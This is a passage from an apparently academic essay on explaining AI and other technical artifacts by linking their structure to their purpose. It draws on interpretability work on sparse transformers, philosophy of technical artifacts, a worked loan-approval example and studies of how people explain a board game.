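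A particular run also depends on the hardware and the data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, which nobody could discover by reading the program. For data, Creel gives the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If the software relies on the number of earlier arrests, and the police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the predictions will reflect that. To see the problem, one has to know how the data was collected.

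Creel argues that each kind of knowledge can be present without the others, so an explainer should choose the kind that answers the question. Further detail is useful only if it could change the answer. A lecturer who asks why newsletters tend to end up in the junk folder needs to know something about the filter's general rule. A developer who suspects that the filter misreads attachments needs the code. If the lecturer asks why one message disappeared last Tuesday, they need the details of that run: the message's text, its score, and the threshold that day.

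LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions, varies the input around one case and fits a simple weighted sum to the system's outputs. For a medical system, it might list sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue as the factors that led to a diagnosis of flu. Creel counts this as partial knowledge of the algorithm, limited to one decision, but stresses that the original system never builds such a list. An explainer can use the list to describe how the system behaves near that case, but it would be false to present it as part of the mechanism.

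Other methods reveal features of the training sample. Google researchers used a network that recognised objects in photographs to generate pictures of what it classified as a dumbbell. The pictures included forearms, presumably because the training photographs so often showed someone lifting the weight. The researchers might not have noticed this from the network's correct answers alone.

### What layer and parameter counts leave out

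Descriptions of AI systems often begin with size, such as 80 layers and 70 billion parameters. These figures matter to people buying hardware because they affect how much memory the model needs and how much each answer costs, but they explain very little about how the system produces its answers. A network has the same number of layers and parameters before training, when its weights are random and its outputs are useless. Two networks with the same layout can also learn different tasks.

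Even a complete list of the weights would not help much. Creel points out that a person with the list and enough patience could compute how every neuron (a small unit that combines several inputs into one number) responds to a new image and predict how the network will classify it. That person would still not know why the network gets the image right or how much each neuron contributed.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the function of a single weight can be described. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the network's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short descriptions of those places, and the researchers checked the best one against new text. The description was reliable for only 1.5 per cent of sampled weights in one ordinary network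 and 0.4 per cent in another. A weight that fails this test may still have a describable function in combination with others, so the result is mainly evidence against explaining a network one weight at a time.

### A circuit for closing quotation marks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find larger units that they can explain. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes the field as explaining a model's behaviour by its internal components and the computations they carry out. A circuit is a small part of the network responsible for a particular ability. The main obstacle is that ordinary networks tend to spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several concepts.

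Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tackled this obstacle by changing the training. At OpenAI, they trained small language models on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, so the model cannot easily spread a computation across many neurons.

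They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a set level. To remove a node, which is a single neuron or channel, they froze it at its average value so that it no longer responded to the input. The remaining nodes formed the circuit. When they instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

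One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in two steps. First, an early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first number is positive for either kind of mark, while the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head (a component that copies information from one position in the text to another) uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the position where the quotation has to close. The sign of the copied number determines which mark the model predicts.

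Gao and colleagues put a second circuit to a more demanding test. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error in cases outside the original task is better evidence for the structural description than a tidy diagram.

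This method has severe limits. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret the most capable models fully in this way. They chose three circuits that looked simple and examined them by hand, spending about a day on each. They acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. In a preliminary experiment, they linked a sparse model to an ordinary one and altered the number that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model. The change carried over and made the ordinary model much more likely to produce the other mark, which suggests that the two models work in related ways.

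Work from 2026 extends the approach a little. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a sparse model of ordinary English in which 11 neurons nearly reproduce the full model's behaviour on one prompt. Fifty or fewer neurons were enough for 14 of 15 further prompts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable descriptions for about 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and about 10 per cent in another, much larger shares than in the ordinary models.

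Findings about large commercial models are coarser. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports one. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, summarise it as the discovery of reportable content within a band of intermediate layers, a much larger region than 12 nodes. Someone explaining the supplier's chat assistant today can describe its instructions, tools and filters exactly, but must be far vaguer about the model at the centre.

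### When a part "detects" something

Gao and colleagues call the first number in the quotation circuit a "quote detector". The name is convenient, but like "screwdriver" it implies a function, since a detector can fail by missing things or raising false alarms. In purely structural terms, the number is positive at both kinds of opening quotation mark.

People name the parts of an AI system by their functions at every level. A mail server's administrator uses "spam filter" to name one component by its function, and leaves its inner workings to others. For the filter's developers, the filter is the whole artifact, and its components have names such as "word splitter" and "classifier". The classifier in turn has parts that need functional names. A function at one level is therefore part of the structure at the level above, where people use the component without asking what it consists of.

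A structural description must leave out what the whole artifact is for. The thesis doesn't require removing every functional word, which would make the description almost unreadable. The description can name the functions of the parts, as long as those functions are causal roles and somebody could replace each name with a lower-level description. "Quote detector" is acceptable because the researchers can say which connections make the number positive. "The part that understands the customer" would not be acceptable, since nobody could say what to put in its place.

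Such names also need evidence. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports attention heads that attended to the right words for a task but played no causal part in it. Removing some other heads improved performance. Researchers can also mistake a useful part for a useless one. In an arithmetic circuit that *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examined, removing one head made no difference by itself, but accuracy fell further when the researchers removed it together with two others. The head was a backup, so it would have seemed useless if they had only removed parts one at a time.

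A name may also be accurate only for the task researchers studied. Gao and colleagues checked their nodes against all the training text and found that some, but not all, kept a single meaning across it. The safest wording mentions the task, as in "when the model closes quoted text, this part marks where the text opened". This is longer, but it prevents a listener from assuming that the part does the same thing everywhere.

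### Whether software counts as structure

Kroes had physical structures in mind, and much of the literature still does. *Technological Understanding* describes an artifact as achieving its aim by "producing a phenomenon through its physical structure". A training sample and a set of weights don't seem physical in this way. The same weights can be stored on a thousand machines at once, and destroying one machine leaves them intact. Creel likewise treats an algorithm as an abstract mathematical object that a program realises. If structure must be physical, most of what this section has described so far would not be structure.

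Ratti counts virtual components as structure, along with material ones, such as hardware, and mixtures of the two. This seems right for explanation, because a list of weights with the code that uses them describes how the artifact works without mentioning what it is for. Like a screwdriver's measurements, this description also supports prediction, since anyone with the weights, the code and a message can calculate the message's score.

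Kroes's emphasis on matter still has a point, because weights that no machine loads cannot filter mail. The virtual description is best understood as a description of running machines that ignores the differences between them. Those differences usually don't affect the outputs, but when they do, as when cosmic rays flip bits, the explanation has to include the hardware.

Technical requirements, which Ratti also lists among the virtual components, and practitioners' standards fit less well in the structural description. A requirement that the filter catch 95 of every 100 spam messages specifies what the filter ought to do, so it belongs to the functional description. The structural description can record that the developers had this target and stopped training when they reached it, because that is a fact about how they built the filter. The marks in the training sample should be described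 with the same care, because they record which messages somebody judged to be spam, and a lecturer may judge differently.

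## Connecting the build to the purpose

A lecturer could read descriptions of the spam filter's structure and purpose and still not know why it blocks messages above one score rather than another. Explaining this requires bridges, which are statements that connect a feature of the structure with a purpose it serves or fails to serve. Bridges are necessary because nobody can deduce either description from the other.

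### Why neither description implies the other

Kroes made the case in 1998 with the Newcomen engine, an early steam engine that drained mines from about 1712. A fire turns water into steam, which takes up far more space than the water did. When the operator opens a valve, steam enters a cylinder and the piston rises. The operator then closes the valve and injects cold water, which condenses the steam and leaves a partial vacuum. The atmosphere pushes the piston down, and a large beam transfers this motion to the pump rods and lifts them, after which the cycle starts again.

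This causal chain explains why the pump rods move up and down, but not why the engine's function is to drive pumps. The facts about steam and air pressure imply that the engine moves the rods, but not that moving the rods is what the engine is *for*. If somebody connects the beam to a flywheel and uses the engine to run spinning machines, the engine has a different function, although everything in the account of the steam and the piston is still true. If that account logically implied a function, it would have to imply both driving pumps and running spinning machines.

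Extending the description to include whatever is attached to the beam would explain how the engine raises water or turns a shaft, but these would still be only effects, not functions. Kroes compares the engine to the moon, whose motion causes the tides without having the function of producing them.

A design also cannot be deduced from its requirements, because several designs can satisfy the same requirements. This is the better objection to reading the slogan "form follows function" as the claim that a design follows logically from its requirements. The design writer David Pye objected instead that requirements usually conflict, so no design could follow from them. Kroes replies that this gets the logic wrong, because contradictory premises imply every conclusion and therefore every design.

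*Structure and Coherence of Two-Model-Descriptions of Technical Artefacts* (Krohs, 2009) uses the transistor to illustrate both gaps. A transistor can amplify a current or switch it on and off, so one structure can have two functions. A vacuum tube can also amplify and a relay can also switch, although neither physically resembles a transistor.

### From a cause to a means

Engineers connect structure and function all the time, and Kroes describes how. They work out from the function what kind of motion the pumps need, and specify it in purely physical terms. They also work out from the structure what motion the beam will make. Structure and function are connected if that motion satisfies the specification.

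Even then, the match shows only that the engine is suitable for driving pumps, not that this is its function. Everything that drives pumps may need certain properties, but a machine can have those properties without being for driving pumps. Inferring the function from the properties would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

In the last step of his account, Kroes turns the causal claim that running the engine moves the pump rods into a rule of action, "to move the pump rods, run the engine." The rule doesn't follow logically from the causal claim, but people can rely on it if the claim is well tested and nothing interferes. The rule makes running the engine a means to an end, and this is how the engine acquires a function.

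The rule can be reliable even if the theory behind it is wrong. Triewald, who described the engine in 1734, thought steam was "nothing but moist air". But he knew it expanded when heated and shrank when cold water hit it, which was enough to explain how the engine drove a pump.

But a rule of action isn't enough to identify a function. "To burn a lot of coal, run the engine" is just as reliable, but nobody ran the engine for that reason. An explainer must also state who wants the effect and why. In 1998, Kroes had already tied functions to a context of human action. His paper *Coherence of structural and functional descriptions of technical artefacts* (2006) ends by suggesting that any account of how the two descriptions fit together must refer to an artifact's intentional features.

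Krohs asks what a successful combination of the two descriptions looks like. A physical and a functional model of an artifact can't contradict each other, because they describe different relations among largely the same objects. In physics, by contrast, two models of the same process are usually incompatible alternatives. The physical model of a transistor covers a piece of semiconductor with three connections, along with its resistances and the factor by which it multiplies a current. The functional model describes the same piece of semiconductor as amplifying a signal. The physical model doesn't include signals, since different currents can carry the same signal.

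But two sets of statements about unrelated subjects don't contradict each other either, and nobody would call them a coherent description. Krohs therefore requires the models to be of different kinds, to concern the same thing and to describe the same aspect of it. A physical model of how a radio heats up and a functional model of how it receives programmes don't meet the last condition. He writes the combined description as

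T₂ = ⟨O_p ∪ O_f, R_p, R_f, I_p ∩ I_f⟩

where O stands for the objects, R for the relations among them and I for the situations in which people intend to apply the model. The letters p and f mark the physical and the functional model. The combination pools the objects, keeps the two sets of relations separate, and covers only the situations that both models share.

A theory of function then maps the functional relations onto the physical ones. For the transistor, it maps amplification onto the multiplication of current. One functional relation may correspond to several physical ones. In these terms, a bridge is a sentence that states one such mapping.

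Krohs deliberately leaves open which theory of function should supply the mapping, so we can't tell from his account alone whether a particular mapping is justified. We can use the conditions of the ICE theory to decide that. Krohs does require the functional model to fit observations as strictly as the physical one, which prevents people from attaching any function they like to an artifact.

### Explaining a refused loan

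An invented loan model is small enough to show how a bridge works in full. A bank trained it on records of old personal loans. It uses an applicant's yearly income in thousands of euros, her debt ratio (existing debts divided by yearly income) and the number of payments she has missed in the past two years. These determine a score:

z = 1 + 0.04 × income − 3 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments

A second formula converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, which the bank treats as the probability that she will repay:

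p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

An applicant who earns 40,000 euros, owes 20,000 and has missed one payment gets a score of 1 + 1.6 − 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.3, which makes p about 0.57. These formulas don't determine whether she should get the loan.

That depends on what the bank wants, which is to make money on its loans. It gains 3,000 euros if a borrower repays and loses 7,000 if the borrower defaults. On average, a loan therefore earns

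3,000 × p − 7,000 × (1 − p) = 10,000 × p − 7,000

This is zero when p = 7,000/10,000 = 0.70, so the bank lends only if p is at least 0.70. Her p is 0.574, so the bank refuses the application. Lending to her would cost it about 1,260 euros on average.

The threshold belongs to both descriptions. In the code, 0.70 is a number that the program compares with p, and nobody could learn from the weights why it isn't 0.60. For the bank, it is the point below which loans would lose money on average. Saying that the bank refuses applications below 0.70 for that reason connects the two descriptions. As with the pumps and the engine, the purpose sets a specification, and the structure produces a result to compare with it.

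The bank could explain its refusal in three ways. A letter that describes only the structure might read: "The program multiplied your income in thousands by 0.04, your debt ratio by 3 and your missed payments by 0.8. It added the first result to 1 and subtracted the other two, which gave 0.3. It converted this to 0.57, which is below the limit of 0.70, so the output was 'refuse'."

The applicant can use this letter to check whether the bank has the right figures for her. If she is good with numbers and has the conversion formula, she can also work out that without the missed payment z would be 1.1 and p would be 0.75, which is above the limit. But she doesn't know what 0.57 measures or why the limit is 0.70, so she has no basis for questioning the limit.

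A letter that describes only the purpose might read: "We grant loans when we expect to earn more from repayments than we lose through defaults. Your application did not meet this condition." The applicant now knows what the bank wants and can look for a lender with different goals. But she can't check the decision or tell what to change. She might wrongly conclude that she should ask for a smaller loan.

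A letter that connects the two might read: "From your income, debts and payment record, we estimate a 57 per cent chance that you would repay. We gain 3,000 euros if a loan is repaid and lose 7,000 if it is not, so we lend only if the chance is at least 70 per cent. Without your missed payment, the estimate would be 75 per cent and we would lend. We would also lend if you reduced your debts from 20,000 to about 12,700 euros."

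The second figure comes from solving the formulas for the debt ratio. A probability of 0.70 corresponds to a score of about 0.847. With one missed payment, she reaches this score when her debt ratio falls to about 0.317. She can now dispute the missed payment if it is an error, wait until it is more than two years old, or pay off 7,300 euros, provided the bank keeps the same model and figures.

The joined letter also lets the applicant find an option that the bank didn't mention. Suppose her sister guarantees 3,000 euros of the bank's possible loss. The bank would then lose 4,000 on a default, and its break-even point would fall to 4,000/7,000, or 0.571. Her 0.574 is just above that, so she has a good argument for asking the bank to reconsider. She couldn't have found this argument in the formulas, because the guarantee changes none of the inputs, or in a general statement about profit.

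Such advice needs care, because a change in one input can affect another. If the bank varied only the income in its formula, it would tell her she needs to earn about 53,700 euros. But a higher income also reduces her debt ratio, so if she still owes 20,000 euros, an income of about 47,700 is enough. The bank also shouldn't tell her that paying off debts will make her more reliable. The weights reflect which applicants repaid in the past, and people who pay off debts to get a loan may behave differently.

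Experiments are needed to test whether real listeners understand more from explanations that connect the build to the purpose. This model is also unusually easy to explain this way because it has three inputs with plain names. A large neural network may have no equally clear place to connect the two.

### Finding the bridges in a larger system

A real loan system has many more parts, so an explainer has to decide where to look for bridges. De Ridder's *Mechanistic artefact explanation* (2006) describes two strategies for explaining how an artifact works. The top-down strategy divides the artifact's overall behaviour into simpler behaviours until the explainer can assign each one to a part. The bottom-up strategy starts with the parts and their properties and shows how they produce the overall behaviour.

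Thomas Edison used both top-down and bottom-up explanation in his 1878 patent for the phonograph, which recorded speech by pressing a pattern into metal foil on a rotating cylinder. He wrote that the mouthpiece "may be of any desired character" as long as it had slots or holes to strengthen hissing consonants. This is top-down because it states what the part must do and leaves its construction open. His account of the cylinder is bottom-up because he first specified the helical groove and the attached shaft, then explained how they contribute to the recording.

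A top-down explanation of the loan system starts with the bank's need to separate profitable from unprofitable loans and works down to the parts built to meet it. Separating them requires an estimate of the chance of repayment, a break-even point, and a comparison between the two. The learned model supplies the estimate, the finance department's figures supply the break-even point, and a line of code makes the comparison. A bottom-up explanation starts with the weights and follows one application through the formulas.

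According to De Ridder, dividing an artifact by behaviour can give a different result from dividing it by physical parts. Several parts may share one behaviour, and one part may contribute to several. In the loan model, for example, income raises the score directly and also lowers the debt ratio. An explainer who looks for exactly one purpose for each part, or one part for each purpose, will miss these connections.

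De Ridder argues that a top-down account is often enough for everyday purposes, even if the explainer knows little about how the parts do their jobs. If the bank replaced its formula with a different learned model, the account of estimate, break-even point and comparison would still be correct. Engineers who build or repair the system are more likely to need the bottom-up account.

Still, the structure limits how an explainer can divide the behaviour. Edison's patent included other recording devices, such as one that deposited varying amounts of ink on paper, and explaining that device would involve different steps. Similarly, a bank that rejected everyone with a missed payment would have no break-even step to describe. The top-down strategy explains nothing about very simple artifacts. The only way to explain a bent-wire paperclip is to describe how the springy metal pushes back when somebody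 bends its loops apart. A single weight in the loan model also can't be divided into simpler behaviours, so an explainer has to refer to the old loans from which the training engine calculated it.

Teachers planning a lesson also have to choose a starting point and decide what else to cover. Winkelnkemper and colleagues designed the ARIadne model to help them. A, R and I stand for architecture, relevance and interaction, and the model adds features and genesis (the history of how an artifact came to be). Each perspective has its own questions, which the table applies to the loan system.

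| Perspective | Questions | Answers for the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Features | What can one do with it? | Submit an application and receive an approval or refusal |
| Relevance | What do people use it for, what do they associate with it, and how does it affect society? | Profitable lending, applicants' hopes and worries, access to credit |
| Architecture | How does it work and what are its parts? | Two formulas, a threshold and the code that compares p with it |
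| Genesis | How did it come about, and why is it the way it is now? | Training on old loans, and a threshold calculated from gains and losses |
| Interaction | How do people use it, and in what role? | The applicant supplies figures, and a loan officer reads the result |

Winkelnkemper and colleagues recommend starting with features, in the everyday sense of a product's features rather than a model's inputs. They adapt this idea from Pieter Vermaas, who describes artifacts in five layers: goals, actions, functions, behaviours and structures. A feature corresponds to the middle layer and has two sides, because the artifact must be technically capable of it and people must see it as something the artifact does for them. A feature that customers have requested but nobody has built exists only on the side of Relevance. A technical capability can also exist before people see a use for it. WhatsApp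 had always allowed groups with a single member, but one user turned this into a feature when she created a group, removed the only other member, and used it for her shopping lists.

They warn against confusing features with goals. A messaging app can send text, but it can't maintain a friendship, even if that is why people use it. If maintaining friendships could be a feature, developers could solve social problems by adding the right features.

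Their worked example starts from the fact that callers can reach a mobile phone without knowing where it is. A landline number led to a particular pair of wires, so the exchange could always route the call. With early mobile services in the United States, callers had to know which area the phone was in, and the call ended if the phone moved out of range of its radio tower. In terms of Relevance, these limits were acceptable for calling a building site but not for calling a travelling salesman. Engineers therefore changed the Architecture. Phones now register with the tower that has the strongest signal, a central database records which tower that is, and the network passes calls from one tower to the next. The database also raises a question of Relevance, because it allows surveillance and people disagree about who should have access to it and for how long.

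This path works well for explaining the loan system. A teacher could begin with a refused loan, ask how the program produced the refusal, arrive at the threshold, and ask why somebody set it at 0.70. The answer involves the bank's gains and losses, which raises the question of whether a bank should decide on this basis alone. Winkelnkemper and colleagues concede that their account of mobile networks makes the engineers' decisions look inevitable. They recommend considering alternatives at every stage. Ethernet networks, for example, connect devices without a central database of locations.

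After identifying a feature, the explainer still has to give the reasoning that connects the build to the purpose. "The system approves or refuses applications" belongs to both Architecture and Relevance, but it doesn't explain why the threshold serves the bank's purpose. The bank supplied that reasoning with its break-even calculation.

### Detecting a false bridge

The easiest faulty explanation to spot is one that describes a system's build and its purpose without connecting them. Suppose the bank writes, "Our model considers your income, debts and payment record. We are committed to responsible lending." Both sentences may be true, but the first describes the model's inputs and the second states the bank's aim. The applicant can ask which part of the system makes the lending responsible, and how. If the bank can't name one, it hasn't explained how the model serves that aim.

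When the bank does name a part, its claim has a causal half and a purposive half. The causal half is that the part has a certain effect, which people can test by changing the part or its input. Suppose the bank claims that it counts missed payments to keep out everyone who has missed any. An applicant with an income of 60,000 euros, a debt ratio of 0.2 and two missed payments has a p of 0.77 and gets the loan, so the causal half of the claim is false.

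The same method can expose a mistake about a single decision. The bank told the applicant that it would have lent to her if she had not missed a payment. An auditor can submit a copy of her application with no missed payments. If the system still refuses, something outside the formulas must be responsible, perhaps a separate rule that rejects every applicant with a debt ratio above 0.45. The bank's calculation would then be correct for the learned model but wrong for the system that made the decision.

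The purposive half needs a different test, because a part can have an effect that nobody put it there to produce. The threshold excludes people who are likely to default, but that doesn't show that it is meant to protect them from loans they can't repay, even if the bank claims it is. Suppose the bank raises its interest rate and gains 7,000 euros on each repaid loan instead of 3,000. The break-even point falls to 7,000/14,000, or 0.50, and the applicant with 0.57 gets her loan. The higher interest if anything makes her more likely to default, so a threshold meant to protect her wouldn't have fallen. This one follows the bank's profits, and any protection it gives applicants is a side effect.

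A bridge can also fail when the bank is honest about its purpose and the code runs exactly as written. The 0.70 threshold serves that purpose only if about 70 of every 100 applicants with that estimate repay. If only 60 do, the bank loses an average of 1,000 euros on each such loan.

De Ridder's account of malfunction helps to locate the fault. An explanation of how a broken artifact *should* work is still useful, because someone can compare what each part should do with what it does. Here the comparison in the code and the break-even calculation are both correct, so the remaining possible source of the fault is the model's estimate of repayment. The bank can check that estimate against its records for applicants above the threshold, but it has no such records for the people it refused. To find out whether 57 of every 100 refused applicants with an estimate of 0.57 would have repaid, it would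 have to lend to some of them or learn how they repaid other lenders.

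## Choosing the order and balance for a listener

The bank's third letter to the refused applicant began with the model's estimate and then stated what the bank wanted. It could have begun with the bank's aim, or given one side more space than the other. Under the dual nature thesis, a full description needs both sides, but the thesis doesn't settle their order or balance. Some researchers have recorded people explaining an artifact in whatever order they liked, and others have asked people which order they think is best. The results seem to conflict, because explainers tend to start with the structure, but most adults think an explanation should start with the purpose.

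### How people explain a board game

In *Quarto!*, two players take turns placing 16 different pieces on a four-by-four board. The first to complete a line of four pieces that share a trait (height, shade, shape or solidity) wins. Each player picks the piece that the opponent must place next.

In a 2023 study, Terfloth and colleagues recorded 20 pairs of people, most of them students. One person in each pair had learned the game beforehand and explained it to someone who didn't know it. The explainers were told to give the listener a chance of winning. The game was not in the room. The explanations lasted between two and 16 minutes, and about seven on average.

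Two coders, one of them Terfloth, marked which passages in every transcript dealt with Architecture and which with Relevance. Architecture covered the pieces, the board and the rules. Relevance covered strategic advice, remarks on how complex or interesting the game is, and one explainer's complaint that losing is always your own fault, because you handed over the winning piece. The coders' agreement was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when three people who didn't know the theory applied the same manual to three transcripts, their agreement with the original coding was only 0.53, so the line between the two sides is less obvious than it would seem from the first figure.

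The coders marked 878 passages, 605 as Architecture and 273 as Relevance. Architecture was most dominant in the first third of an explanation, when explainers introduced the components they would refer to later, which Terfloth and colleagues call "laying out the tools". Relevance was most prominent in the middle third, though Architecture stayed ahead overall. Listeners who summed up what they had understood also talked mainly about Architecture.

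Soon after each explanation, the researchers watched the recording with the explainer and asked about selected scenes. They analysed 20 scenes from ten of these interviews. The explainers gave 28 reasons for beginning with Architecture, 26 of which came from their own plans rather than the listener's apparent needs. Two explainers said they had to describe the components before they could explain the goal. Others wanted to give the listener a picture of the game, and one compared the board to a small chessboard. Of the 17 reasons for moving on to Relevance, nine concerned what the listener needed to know and eight concerned the explainer's own plan. One listener couldn't see why anyone would choose a piece for an opponent who might win with it, so the explainer had to explain the point of the rule.

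A purpose can also guide an explanation before anyone mentions it. One explainer described the pieces and their similarities in detail because, for that person, the game was really about finding similarities. This became clear in the interview, whereas the transcript alone would show only a description of pieces.

The proportions partly reflect the setting. The researchers kept the game out of the room because they expected explainers to say less about the pieces if both people could see them. They think its absence made the explanations only slightly less natural, but it could have considerably raised the number of statements about pieces. Terfloth and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can play *Quarto!* without knowing the rules, whereas people can use many digital artifacts competently without knowing how they work. They doubt that an explainer could begin with all the important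 components of a much more complex artifact, because listeners couldn't remember them.

### What explainers assume about their listeners

In a spoken explanation, the explainer watches for signs of confusion, the listener asks questions and objects, and each affects what the other says next. Researchers call this co-construction. It requires the explainer to keep track of what the listener knows and wants to know.

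In *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*, Michael Schaffer and his co-authors studied how explainers do this. They interviewed nine people before and after each explained *Quarto!*, and showed them recordings of key moments. This paper and the 2023 study quote the same interview answer, so at least some of these people took part in both, and the two sets of findings are not independent.

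Before they met their listeners, the explainers expected them to be interested mostly in Relevance, such as winning, strategy and good company. Their interviews contained 107 statements about such interests and 58 about interests in Architecture. Yet they began their explanations with pieces and rules. Schaffer and colleagues suspect the explainers assumed that listeners already knew what board games were for.

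Most explanations began almost as a monologue and became a dialogue in the middle, by which point explainers were relying on what listeners said. When explainers looked back at this stage, 18 of their mentions of an interest in Relevance referred to one the listener had voiced, and five to one they had merely assumed. Schaffer and colleagues conclude that explainers had particular trouble anticipating questions about Relevance. The counts don't clearly show that the trouble was particular to Relevance, because the ratio for Architecture was similar (50 to 16). They suggest that explainers learn about either kind of interest mainly by being asked. Several explainers said they had been too busy explaining to pay attention to the listener's needs.

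Explainers also stopped before listeners understood everything. The remaining gaps were often about what to do in a particular situation on the board, and explainers thought listeners would have to play the game to fill them.

In a later experiment, *Navigating the dual nature*, Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026) tested how far explainers adapt when a listener makes an interest obvious. They had 72 participants explain the game *Quarto!* to listeners who were working with the researchers. The listeners pretended not to know the game and showed interest in either its Architecture (its pieces and rules) or its Relevance (what makes it worth playing). When listeners showed interest in Relevance, the share of statements about it rose from 28 to 40 per cent, but Architecture still accounted for the other 60 per cent.

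Explainers had noticed the interest in Relevance. *Do Explainers Perceive the Explainees' Specific Interests and Knowledge?* likewise reports that explainers can tell when a listener asks for one side. But the explainers in the 2026 experiment assumed both groups of listeners were equally interested in Architecture. In *Between Function and Meaning*, TRR 318's summary of the experiment, Terfloth says that people adapted their explanations when this fit their own plan.

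The experiment can't show whether adapting helped, because the listeners already knew the game. It also leaves open why Architecture kept its majority. Terfloth and colleagues point out that the explainers may have shared an intuition about teaching, or that people may need to know that much about an artifact's structure to understand it.

### Why people want to hear the purpose first

McCarthy and Keil (2022), in *A Right Way to Explain?*, asked 160 adults in the United States whether a teacher explaining a machine, or a part of an animal or plant, should first cover how it works or what it is for. Their regression estimate corresponds to about nine in ten people choosing the purpose. This might seem a good reason for teachers to do the opposite of what the *Quarto!* explainers did.

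People might have chosen function only because they like hearing about purposes. McCarthy and Keil therefore showed another 320 people a single explanation containing both function and mechanism and asked them to rate its order from 1 to 100. Explanations that put function first scored about 18 points higher than those that put mechanism first.

Further studies suggest that the preference for hearing about function first partly reflects a preference for hearing about wholes before parts. Participants wanted to hear about a whole machine before its parts, and about a part before its own parts. A function usually concerns what the whole machine does in the world, while a mechanism concerns the pieces inside. McCarthy and Keil separated the two preferences by asking people to choose between the mechanism of the whole and the function of one part, and the preference for function disappeared.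 When the choice was between the mechanism of the whole and the function of a part of a part, people preferred to hear the mechanism first.

People don't necessarily learn better from the order they prefer. Later experiments with the same kind of material compared lessons that followed these preferences with lessons that violated them, and the learners did equally well. They learned something from every order, and the tests were neither too easy nor too hard to reveal a difference. The order only modestly affected how curious or frustrated they felt.

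Explaining the purpose instead of the mechanism may matter more than explaining the purpose first. Waclawek, Fiedler and colleagues studied how to explain Wi-Fi sensors that count pedestrians in the German city of Bamberg in *Crowd-counting technology within the Smart City context* (2024). In an online study, 94 people read about the project's goal of easing overcrowding, and 103 read about how the sensors collect and store data. The first group averaged 7.7 out of 10 on a comprehension test, and the second averaged 7.0. The first group also felt they understood more.

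This is useful evidence from a real digital system, but the comparison was not quite even. The mechanistic text contained technical terms, which may have made it harder to read, and the correct answers to some questions depended on which text the person had seen. The result therefore shows that people understood a short text about the goal better than one about the sensors, but it doesn't show that hearing about the goal first would help them understand the sensors. Waclawek and colleagues still recommend starting with the goal, partly because a satisfying explanation may make people curious about the mechanism.

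### Does the structure serve as a scaffold?

In *Bridging the Dual Nature*, Terfloth and colleagues try to resolve the conflict. They argue that the work on preferences, which they cite in its journal version, *A right way to explain?* (McCarthy and Keil, 2023), is compatible with starting from Architecture. Relevance may be easier to take in and may give people a sense of understanding, but that sense could be superficial without some grasp of the Architecture. On this view, explainers deliberately put Architecture first so that listeners have something to connect the purpose to when they hear about it.

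Some of this is plausible. Several explainers in the 2023 study said they meant the components as groundwork. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* supports the idea that people feel less sure of their understanding when they think about a mechanism. In the Bamberg study, people's sense of understanding correlated only weakly (0.25) with their test scores, so a listener who feels well informed may not be.

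But the argument doesn't show that Architecture should come *first*. If knowing only the purpose makes for superficial understanding, the explainer should add the structure, but could add it second. The purpose could just as well be the scaffold. McCarthy and Keil mention older experiments in which people understood and remembered much less of a very ambiguous passage if they hadn't first seen a title or picture indicating its subject.

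Terfloth and colleagues also cite the psychologist Nancy Pennington, who found in 1987 that programmers usually form a model of how a program runs before one of the problem it solves. However, someone reading code can see its structure and must work out its purpose. An explainer already knows both and can start with either.

The findings are simpler to reconcile if the *Quarto!* listeners already knew the game's purpose. The researchers had told them that somebody would explain a board game, and most people know what board games are for. The explainers could therefore start with the pieces and still follow the order that McCarthy and Keil's participants preferred.

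How the researchers sorted statements also widened the apparent gap. In the 2024 interviews, Schaffer and colleagues counted the goal of the game as Architecture because it is one of the rules. But players also make their moves in order to complete a line of four, and an ordinary speaker might well call that the purpose. "You win by getting four in a row" would then count as a purpose stated early, rather than as evidence that explainers postpone purposes.

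The preference for wholes over parts also fits. Much of the Relevance content concerned the purpose of a single rule or tactic, and McCarthy and Keil's participants didn't mind hearing how the whole works before hearing what a part is for. The fit is imperfect because explainers often began with the pieces, which are also parts.

Researchers could test these accounts by recording people explaining an unfamiliar artifact whose purpose listeners can't guess. If explainers still began with the structure, the scaffold account would look stronger. Schaffer and colleagues call for research on such artifacts. Their experiment with 104 listeners can't distinguish between the accounts because it varied which side explainers emphasised and whether they joined the two, not which came first.

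### How professionals explain large software systems

An explainer can list all the parts of a game, but a large software system has too many. Developers who join a project often depend on a colleague to explain the design. Rukmono, Zamfirov and colleagues (2025), in *From Expert to Novice*, interviewed 17 software professionals about such explanations, including nine who had given them and eight who had received them.

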